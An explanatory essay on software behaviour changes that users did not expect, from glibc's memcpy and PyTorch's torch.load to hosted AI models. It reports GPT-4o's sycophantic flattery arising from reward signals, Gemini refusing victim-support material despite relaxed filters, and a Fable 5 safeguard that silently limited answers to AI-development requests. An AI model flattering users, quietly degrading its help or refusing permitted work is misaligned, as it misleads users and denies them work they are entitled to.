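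Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, was among those whose videos sounded wrong. In *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, Torvalds (2011) asked glibc's developers to deal with the problem and mentioned that the change had affected other programs too. Sourceware (2011), which hosts glibc's bug tracker, keeps a copy of the report that identifies the change responsible, titled "Improve 64bit memcpy/memmove for Atom, Core 2 and Core i7". Anyone who read that title would have learned that copying would be faster on three families of Intel processor, but not that its direction would change, so in practice the change in behaviour was unannounced as well as unsignalled.

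People then argued about who was at fault. glibc's defenders blamed Adobe, because Flash had broken a written rule. The Fedora bug was marked "not a bug", and LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs*, a news item from that November, predicted more trouble until every project with sloppy `memcpy` calls had fixed them. In response to fears of new security holes, one participant on Fedora's developer mailing list insisted that the update only exposed existing bugs.

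Torvalds agreed that the result of such a call was "technically 'undefined'" but thought this was irrelevant. In a comment preserved by Launchpad, he explained that the kernel's developers have a strict rule against regressions. If people depend on an unintended side effect, the developers try to keep it working unless they have a major reason not to. He saw no real reason to copy backwards. He also admitted that he had made the same mistake as Flash in Git, his program for tracking versions of code.

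The request for Fedora to step in, *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, went to its steering committee. One objector replied that Fedora had never supported proprietary software and that users could already get round the problem by installing the 32-bit version of Flash, loading a replacement `memcpy` before starting the browser, or running a script that edited the Flash file to call `memmove` instead. In the mailing-list discussion of the same name, Adams (2010) accepted that, under the standard, `memcpy` was "free to explode the universe" when the source and destination overlapped. But Adams complained that people were treating Flash as the only program to make this easy mistake, when somebody had already found another in Fedora itself.

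The glibc side had the better argument about who broke the rule, but that doesn't settle who should have acted. The people hearing the noise couldn't correct Flash's source code. Only Adobe could, while glibc's developers could help every affected program at once. Adobe eventually acted, and Launchpad's *Strange beeping sound when viewing flash video* lists released fixes for both Flash and glibc.

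glibc's fix used *symbol versioning*, which lets a library keep two functions with the same name and give each a version label. When a developer builds a program, the build tools record the label of each function it uses. From version 2.14, in 2011, glibc offered two versions of `memcpy`:

- Programs built earlier asked for the function under its old label and got one that handled overlaps safely, like `memmove`.
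- Programs built against the new glibc asked for the new label and got the faster function.

Flash worked again without anybody rebuilding it. Fedora closed JCHuynh's report on 12 July 2011, more than nine months after it was filed. However, the method requires glibc to keep the old function indefinitely, and a program built with the new label won't start on a system with an older glibc. The method also protects a faulty program only until its developer rebuilds it, because the new build gets the fast `memcpy`. The sound may then go wrong again even though nobody has edited the code.

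Java can produce a similar delay by accident. Chen and colleagues describe a library that raises its maximum number of retries from 3 to 5. Java's compiler copies fixed values like this into the programs that use them, so a program built earlier keeps using 3 until somebody rebuilds it. In both cases, when a user gets the new behaviour depends on when a developer last built the program, which few users would think to check.

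### Warning users in advance

The gamma change has become a standard example of a change that gives no sign of itself. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a listing in which the programmer is "unaware that behavior changed". In fact scikit-learn had been warning programmers for more than a year. It did so as follows:

1. In version 0.20, the maintainers replaced the default value of gamma with a placeholder that behaved like `auto`. This let the library distinguish a programmer who had chosen `auto` from one who had left gamma out.
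2. If a programmer left it out and the new formula would give a different value, the library printed a warning that the default would change in version 0.22. Setting gamma explicitly to either value made the warning go away.
3. Version 0.22 switched the default to `scale` and dropped the warning.

Scikit-learn released version 0.20 on 25 September 2018 and version 0.22 on 3 December 2019, according to its release notes for the two versions, so users had 14 months' notice. They could also put off the change for as long as they liked by writing `gamma='auto'`. The script that Montandon and colleagues ran under version 0.21 would have printed the warning along with its accuracy of 0.05.

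The method works only if people see the warning and understand it. One programmer who got it in November 2018 took it for an error and asked on a forum how to fix it. For other planned changes, scikit-learn had used a type of warning that Python hides by default. The maintainers had forced Python to show these warnings, but this interfered with users' own settings. In version 0.22 they switched to a type that Python always shows. Anyone who upgraded directly from version 0.19 to 0.22 would have missed the gamma warning. Skipping versions is risky in general. In Java projects that Chen and colleagues cite, 11.58% of updates to the latest version of a library broke something, compared with 4.35% of updates to the next version.

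Even programmers who followed the advice could find that gamma changed when they upgraded. The original formula for `scale` mistakenly used the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the maintainers corrected this in version 0.20.3, a bug-fix release. On the newsgroup posts, the correction would have raised gamma from about 0.003 to about 1. Programmers who had written `gamma='scale'` to get rid of the warning had named a formula that the maintainers could still change. Setting gamma to a number would have avoided this.

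Release notes can also warn people, though they too depend on what the maintainers know. Each set of scikit-learn's notes begins with a list of models that may come out differently when fitted with the same data and settings, and a caution that the list may be incomplete. The list for version 0.20 includes a change that was missing from the notes for 0.19. The list for 0.22 leaves out `SVC`, so it would not have helped anyone who had missed the warning about gamma.

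Montandon and colleagues advise programmers to use defaults while experimenting and to set values explicitly in finished programs. They quote a scikit-learn maintainer who complained that "people use default parameters when they shouldn't". Setting values explicitly protects programs from changed defaults, but it also means they miss improvements. A programmer who had written out all 14 `SVC` defaults in 2018 would still have an accuracy of 0.05 on the newsgroup posts. A tool that points out changed defaults during an update may be more practical. *DABCheck* (Barros, Bicalho and Montandon, 2025) presents a plugin for finding these changes in Python libraries.

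Most projects give less notice than scikit-learn. In one count of 22,205 Maven libraries, only 5.4% marked any function as due for removal. scikit-learn still used the same approach in 2026, when it announced a new default for scoring models built by logistic regression, a common statistical method. Users can again silence the warning by choosing a scoring rule themselves.

### Changing only code that declares a new version

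The developers of Go, a programming language from Google, wanted to correct a rule about loops that had led almost everyone who used the language into mistakes. Suppose a program loops through the values a, b and c and starts a background task to print each one. In older versions of Go, all three tasks shared a single loop variable. By the time the tasks ran, the variable usually held the last value, so the program printed c three times. Under the new rule, each pass through the loop gets its own variable, and the program prints a, b and c in some order. Go's *Proposal* for the change argues that programmers share the variable by accident far more often than on purpose.

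Each Go project has a file called `go.mod`, which states the version of the language that the project is written for. The developers used this line to decide which rule to apply:

1. They discussed the idea publicly in the autumn of 2022 and published a formal proposal the next year.
2. Go 1.21, in August 2023, included a preview. Programmers could switch on the new rule for all their loops and see whether their tests still passed.
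3. Google switched it on for all its own Go code at the start of May 2023. In September, Chase and Cox (2023), in *Fixing For Loops in Go 1.22*, reported on The Go Blog that nobody had found a problem in production in the four months since.
4. Go 1.22, in February 2024, applied the new rule only to projects whose `go.mod` file declared version 1.22 or later. A project that declared an older version kept the old rule, even when its developers used the new compiler.

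Google's trial also produced the kind of evidence that the `parseInt` debate lacked. According to Go Wiki's *LoopvarExperiment*, the new rule made tests fail in about 1 of every 8,000 test packages, and all of these tests had previously passed when they should have failed. In a typical case, a test was supposed to check that 1, 2, 4 and 6 were all even, but the checks ran in parallel and shared a variable, so all four tested 6. Under the new rule, one check tested 1, and the test correctly failed.

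Google also ran an automatic checker for this mistake, and it flagged about 20 packages in 8,000. In about 19 of those 20, the test was faulty but the program it tested was fine, so the test kept passing after the change. In the remaining one, the new rule would have exposed a hidden bug. Google found no case in which the change made a correct test fail. This meets Wirfs-Brock's condition that a change should fix more bugs than it creates, at least for Google's code. Other companies may have loops that Google's programmers would never write, and a trial based on tests can't detect problems in code that has no tests.

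The version line works better for loops than Mozilla's strict-mode compromise did for `parseInt`. Each loop belongs to one project, so that project's version line determines which rule the compiler applies. `parseInt` is a shared function, so Mozilla had to work out whose code was calling it.

Go programmers could find out about the change a year before it arrived, and they can put it off indefinitely by leaving the version line alone. But many will change that line for other reasons, such as to use a new feature. Go also requires a project to declare a version at least as new as the versions its libraries declare, so updating a library can raise the project's version. All the project's loops then switch to the new rule without an error message.

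In March 2026, a contributor to *Go 1.22’s Loop Variable Fix*, a mailing-list discussion, approved of the new rule for loops that go through a list, but thought it had created new ways to make mistakes in loops that count up with a variable such as `i`. Some of the resulting faults are hard to spot in time, and the contributor said that the Go team had no plans for a tool to find them. The compiler can list every loop that it compiles differently under the new rule, but most of them will be harmless, and a programmer has to know to ask for the list. The main burden on the maintainers is that every future Go compiler has to support both rules for as long as old projects remain in use.

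### Releasing a change in stages

A browser maker can't rely on websites to declare a version, because most never would. When Google changed Chrome's default for cookies in 2020, it turned on the new behaviour for a few users at a time.

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to keep the visitor logged in. Browsers used to send a site's cookies with every request to that site, including requests from other sites' pages. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send a request, such as a payment order, to the visitor's bank. Because the bank's cookie came with the order, the bank's site would treat the order as the customer's.

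The `SameSite` cookie setting limits when browsers send a cookie. `None` sets no limit, which was the old default. With `Lax`, the browser leaves the cookie out of most requests that start on another site but still sends it when the visitor follows an ordinary link. Few sites used the setting, so Google decided that Chrome would treat cookies without it as `Lax`. Sites that needed the old behaviour, such as payment services and login systems shared between several sites, had to set `None` and use an encrypted connection.

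The change went like this:

1. Google announced its plan in May 2019. That autumn, Chrome began to show warnings about affected cookies in its tools for web developers.
2. Chrome 80 came out on 4 February 2020 with the new default included but switched off for most people. Google began to enable it for a small share of users later that month and watched for problems before adding more.
3. On 3 April Google switched it off again. Most sites were ready, it said, but during the early weeks of the pandemic it didn't want to risk disrupting sites for banking, groceries, government services or healthcare.
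4. Google restarted the process on 14 July and began extending the new default to all users in August.

Google could reverse the change in step 3 without asking people to install anything, because it controlled the default remotely. This also meant that the version number was a poor guide to how the browser would behave. Two people with the same copy of Chrome 80 could get different behaviour, and one person could get the old default in January, the new one in March and the old one again in April. A site owner who received a complaint about a failed login might be unable to reproduce it. The gradual release kept the number of complaints small, which limited the harm but also made each fault harder to diagnose.

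Chrome also made a temporary exception for cookies less than two minutes old, sending them with some requests that `Lax` would normally exclude. Without the exception, some payments and logins that send the visitor to another site and straight back would have failed.

Website owners had nine months to learn about the plan, but only those who followed Chrome's announcements or opened its developer tools were likely to hear of it. People using the sites generally learned nothing until a page stopped working. Companies could keep the old default on computers they managed, but site owners couldn't postpone the change for visitors and had to edit their sites' cookies.

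That was harder than adding a base to `parseInt`. Some older versions of Chrome rejected any cookie marked `None`, and Safari on iPhones running iOS 12 treated `None` as the strictest setting. Sites with visitors on both old and new browsers had to work out which browser each visitor was using, or set two cookies and accept whichever came back. An explicit setting protects a program only if every system that reads it interprets it the same way.

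### Breaking programs for the sake of security

Sometimes the old default is dangerous enough that maintainers decide to let programs fail. The maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, did this in 2025 with `torch.load`, the function that opens saved models.

PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file, so loading a model downloaded from a stranger can give that stranger control of the computer. When the `weights_only` setting is on, PyTorch accepts only the model's numbers and a short list of harmless data types.

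1. PyTorch added the setting in version 1.13, in October 2022, but left it off by default.
2. From version 2.4, in July 2024, the library printed a warning whenever a program called `torch.load` without choosing a value.
3. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, switched the setting on by default. A file that contains anything else now stops the program with an error. The message explains how to approve a particular type of data, or how to go back to the old behaviour for a file from a trusted source.

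Upgrading immediately broke programs, including some popular tools for recognising objects in pictures and for generating speech. Many of their users had never called `torch.load` themselves, because another library did it for them. Some had seen the warning six months earlier, but following it meant editing a line of somebody else's code. For this situation, PyTorch provides a setting outside the program that restores the old default wherever the code doesn't specify a value. Users could also stay on version 2.5.

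NumPy had made a similar change in April 2019 without warning users first. Its `allow_pickle` setting controlled whether NumPy would open pickled data, and the developers switched it off by default in version 1.16.3, a bug-fix release, after a security hole was discovered. Their policy normally requires two releases with warnings before such a change. Programs that needed the old default failed with an error, but the fault was easy to trace, and users could restore the old behaviour by setting a single value. A long warning period before a security fix also leaves people exposed for longer. PyTorch's safe option became the default more than two years after it was introduced.

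People notice an error, but they don't always respond by choosing the safer option. Ultralytics, which makes a popular library for recognising objects in images, made its own version of `torch.load` turn `weights_only` off unless the calling code specified a value. This stopped the warnings and kept old models working, but it also restored the dangerous default for the library's users. Somebody had similarly offered JavaScript programmers a replacement that brought back octal.

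In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that, in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` switched on. Version 2.6 had fixed the fault. Programmers who had stayed on 2.5.1 to avoid the new default were therefore still open to attack, even if they had set the safe option explicitly in every call.

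## How an AI model's behaviour changes while the application's code stays the same

PyTorch users could avoid the new default by staying on an old version. Developers whose applications call an AI model hosted by a provider have less control, because the provider can change any part of it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made such changes in 2025 and 2026. Most of what is known about the causes comes from the companies themselves, though users sometimes found independent evidence in their logs.

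### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT, with a newly trained version of the same name. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which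 had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally and their scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

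OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. It ran sets of fixed test questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old one, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It gave the good results more weight than the staff's doubts and released the model.

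The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. People therefore had the sycophantic version for up to five days, with a different system prompt for the last part.

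OpenAI didn't actively announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that the release notes contained too little information about the changes. Users who read them wouldn't have known what to look for, and ChatGPT displayed no warning, so the change was, for practical purposes, unannounced.

Automatic monitoring worked better a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's monitoring tools, which already counted content flags, detected a rise in them. The April release process had no similar measure of flattery.

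### A dated name that moved: Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

Google put dates in the identifiers of its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview versions. On 6 May 2025, it released version 05-06 and redirected requests for the previous version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to the new one. Developers had assumed the dated name referred to a fixed snapshot, but Google was treating it as an alias, so applications that requested the March model now got the May model.

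Google did announce this on the day of the change. At the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post about better coding performance, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". Kilpatrick wrote as if everybody would want the new model. Developers who didn't write software for websites had little reason to read to the end of the post.

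The only sign of the change was `modelVersion`, a field in the responses from Google's service that shows which model produced them. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025), a thread that H_Express started on Google's developer forum, one paying customer posted a truncated response. The request had named the 03-25 model, but the field showed 05-06. The customer had assumed that a wrong model name would produce an error, and so had spent hours looking for a fault in the application's code. Few programs compare the model they requested with the one named in the response.

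Whether an application got the March model depended on how it reached Google:

| Route | Name requested | Model that answered after 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, paid | `preview-03-25` | May version |
| Gemini API, free | `exp-03-25` | March version, until Google paused free access |
| Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses | `preview-03-25` | March version |

Google caused some confusion when it redirected requests for the 03-25 version of Gemini Pro to the 05-06 version. A developer in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) wanted the new model and couldn't understand why the response still named the old one. Another user explained that Google had redirected only the paid preview.

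The developers who checked Vertex AI no longer trusted Google's labels, so they compared the models' outputs instead of relying on the version field. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes how they sent the same requests to each model name, with randomness set as low as possible, and compared the text, the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and the probabilities the model had given those tokens. The results for `preview-03-25` matched those for `exp-03-25` and differed completely from those for 05-06. This is good evidence that Vertex AI had different models behind the two dates, but weaker evidence that the older one was exactly the model of 25 March, because the developers could only compare it with a model under another of Google's own names.

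Several developers in the thread reported that their internal tests were now failing, that responses took longer, or that they had to rewrite their system prompts. One pointed to a public test of how well models remember a long piece of fiction, on which the March version had scored 90% with texts of 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the results under its name were almost the same as those for the May version, while the free `exp-03-25` still scored much higher. Anyone who tested the paid "03-25" after 6 May was testing a different model, so the redirect also affected public test results.

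Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes how an update disrupted apps made by Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, to help victims of sexual violence turn their accounts into reports for legal use. Google lets developers relax its safety filters for purposes like this, and Darcy had done so. After the update, the model refused the material anyway, and some people got stuck halfway through an interview. Another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress told users that their experiences were too explicit to process. Users could see these refusals, unlike a fact left out of a legal summary. Google confirmed that it knew of Darcy's report but didn't explain the cause.

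Techzine also repeats the forum's mistaken complaint that Google replaced the model without notice. Kilpatrick's post shows that Google did give notice, although it was easy to miss and gave nobody time to prepare.

Google replied in the thread eight days later, thanking the developers and saying it would take their feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" into account. It didn't restore the March model or explain the redirect, and it hasn't said what tests it ran beforehand. The results in Kilpatrick's post cover building websites, understanding video and writing code, and the new version may well have been better at all three. But most of the complaints were about long documents, critical judgement and the safety settings.

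In June Google released another preview, which it said addressed feedback on the May version. Opinions in the forum were again divided. In one developer's early tests, the new preview performed better than even the March model, while another developer found that it left important facts out of legal summaries.

### A default, a bug and a system prompt: Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software with its Claude models. It sends a programmer's requests to a model, along with a system prompt and settings, and lets the model read and edit files. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to this surrounding software that led to worse results, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build applications, but not programs that called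 Anthropic's API directly.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, one of its models sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the loss too small to matter. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

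Anthropic and its critics disagree about how openly the company made the change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, wrote that Anthropic had made it "quietly" and that many users felt the company hadn't drawn their attention to it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered that users had been notified by a pop-up in the program. A spokesperson added that the change was in the changelog, the running list of updates. Anthropic's later report also mentions a dialog in the program that explained the reasons for the change.

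If a dialog announced the change, "quietly" is unfair. But people click through dialogs, and when a script runs Claude Code overnight, nobody is there to read one. Users of some versions of Anthropic's desktop program couldn't raise the effort even if they knew about the change. Most users who could raise it stayed on medium, even after Anthropic added start-up notices and a more visible control. Portman's readers had the same trouble getting people to give `parseInt` a base.

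Choosing a setting explicitly didn't always protect people from changes either. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time for two of the settings in ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 Thinking, and by mistake also shortened it for the Extended setting. People who had chosen Extended to get more thinking got less of it for 25 days. OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February and disclosed the mistake the same day. The release notes have no separate entry for the original change on 10 January. Programmers who explicitly wrote `gamma='scale'` in scikit-learn had also been affected by a change to the setting they chose.

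**The bug.** On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to save time and money when somebody returned to an old session. It should have worked like this:

1. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that at each step the model can refer to why it made its previous edits.
2. Anthropic's computers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation in a *cache*, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is away for more than an hour, the copy is gone and the computers have to process the whole conversation again.
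3. When the user came back after such a break, Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once, so that there was less to process. It would then keep all new reasoning as usual.

Because of a bug, Claude Code kept removing Claude's reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the latest piece. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The

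 repeated removals also stopped the conversation from matching the cached copy, which is probably why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code got past human and automatic reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own everyday use of the program. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short automatic test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It couldn't have announced this change in advance because it didn't know about it.

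On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions.

During its investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a "3% quality drop". This overstates the result because the figure comes from a single evaluation. A difference of that size is also hard to tell from chance unless the evaluation has a great many tasks.

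InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic should "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed", particularly since it had published test results obtained with an older prompt. Another user claimed the word limits were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them. The script seemed to improve the results, but it also made Claude reread its sources, so the improvement doesn't prove that the limits had made the results worse.

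The three changes reached different people at different times, so users gave contradictory descriptions of what had gone wrong. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March and at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, observed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models hadn't changed.

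The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing straight away, and that it was thinking less. Cherny replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. According to Nolan, the shift began in late February, before any of the three changes, so those changes can't account for all of it. Since early February, Anthropic had also let Opus 4.6 decide how much to think, which may have contributed.

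### Routers: who answers the message?

In September 2025 many ChatGPT users discovered that the model they had selected wasn't always the one answering. OpenAI had begun to send individual messages in some emotional conversations to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Someone using GPT-4o could ask for a recipe, then mention feeling desperate and get a reply from the slower model, and GPT-4o could answer the next question.

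OpenAI had announced this plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It explained that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, and said that it would soon use them for some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected", but gave no starting date. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system and described its scope more broadly, as conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics".

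OpenAI announced the automatic switching between models, but ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the switching off and found it hard to tell when it had happened. Some accused OpenAI of using a "secret" router. There was no malfunction for internal tests to catch, because the router was doing what OpenAI intended. Users objected to losing the model they had chosen, and a safety test doesn't measure that.

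The router kept changing. In October OpenAI updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, and announced in its release notes that these conversations would go to that model instead. About two months later it removed the router for users on the free and cheapest plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that this also removed the special handling of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model now did better on safety tests. The router had also changed which models people used. According to the same article, soon after its introduction the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

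Better evidence comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding program. In February 2026 OpenAI was diverting some users of its GPT-5.3-Codex model to another model because their activity looked like a possible cyberattack. One of them reported in *Ask HN* (2026) that the program had become slower and felt different in the middle of a working day. The user switched on detailed logs and found that the responses came from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. According to an explanation quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company planned to add notifications. Programs that called the API would instead get an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The error is more disruptive, but a developer would learn at once why the application had stopped.

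Anthropic was more open about a similar arrangement in Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a general-use version of a more powerful model, with unusual limits on how people could use it. When its safeguards flagged a request as risky, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Anthropic announced this at launch, so existing applications did not suddenly change, but a developer who switched to Fable 5 could get answers from two models under one name.

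*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted responses on about 15% of them. The testers could tell which tasks were affected, but those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably show how much the switch lowered performance.

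Another of Fable 5's safeguards applied to requests for help with developing advanced AI models. It could limit how useful the answer was without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's *system card*, the long technical document that accompanies a release. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was incapable of a better one or the safeguard had limited it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called this "secret sabotage".

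*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) criticized the safeguard specifically for being silent and warned that the next one might be undisclosed as well. Within two days, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, though it kept the limits themselves. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

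### Serving software: Claude in August and September 2025

Between early August and early September 2025 several Claude models gave worse answers because of three separate faults in the software and machines that ran them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarizes them:

- Some requests went to the wrong servers.
- Some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
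- The system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one. To save time, the software considers only the most likely tokens. The last fault, in the code for one type of chip, sometimes made the software exclude the most likely token, even though the model's weights had produced the right probabilities.

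*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's status page, which dates the longest problem from 5 August to 4 September. It affected "a small percentage" of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 and grew worse from 29 August. According to Anthropic's later full report, 0.8% of these requests were sent to the wrong server at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Another fault affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

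Anthropic had not intended these changes in behaviour, and users noticed them first. The company had run its usual evaluations and tried new software on a small share of traffic before wider release. It gave several reasons why these checks had failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass an evaluation that marks only the final result. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the affected conversations. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's traffic change, which had looked harmless.

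Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company's account of the problem developed gradually. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models and reported that it had dealt with every cause. It closed the incident on 17 September and published its explanation. Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a worse model at busy times. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't check this directly, but the faults Anthropic described fit the uneven pattern of complaints.

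### When complaints are misleading

Users were right about Claude in 2025 and about Claude Code in 2026, but OpenAI's experience with Codex in the autumn of 2025 is a warning against simply believing users' complaints. Complaints increased after OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September, although its own figures showed no decline. OpenAI gave a group of engineers a week to find the cause. They moved the company's staff to the same set-up as its customers, removed more than 60 switches for optional features, and reviewed over 100 changes to the API. With help from users, they sorted through more than 100 reported problems a day.

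*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports some small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Every request that described the available tools also contained two unintended extra line breaks, but the paper concludes that these made no difference.

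Part of the explanation was how people were using Codex. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and this was happening in a growing share of sessions. Each summary loses some information, so results get worse as summaries accumulate. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. Someone whose project had grown over the summer could honestly report that Codex had become worse, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

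Complaints are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish that a model changed. A user who has read that a model is getting worse will also pay more attention to its next mistake. The `modelVersion` field, the Codex log and the comparison on Vertex AI are better evidence because each identifies a difference without relying on users' impressions. But none of them would have revealed Anthropic's serving faults, because the right model was answering under the right name.

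Similar incidents continued through 2026. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in May the head of Codex acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse for 48 hours. On 27 October, OpenAI told developers that it was investigating a problem with 6.1 Sol in the API, but its first notice gave no cause (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). A title like this doesn't necessarily mean that answers got worse. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, was about requests that failed with an error, which any application would notice.

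### The incidents compared

| Part and change | Announced by the time it took effect? | Signalled? | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights:** GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hardly; the release notes lacked detail | No | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | Up to 5 days | No release test for sycophancy; the A/B test measured approval |
| **Identifier:** Gemini 03-25, May 2025 | Yes, the same day | Only in the version field | Developers | Still in place when Google replied 8 days later | Google hasn't explained |
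| **Default setting:** Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | By a dialog, for people at the screen | Users | 34 days | They showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| **Product software:** Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | No; Anthropic didn't know | No | Users | 15 days | It needed an hour's idle time, and two experiments hid it |
| **System prompt:** Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | Users complained of no notice | No | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |
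| **Router:** ChatGPT's sensitive conversations, September 2025 | Yes, without a date | Only if the user asked | Users | About three months on the cheapest plans | The change was intentional |
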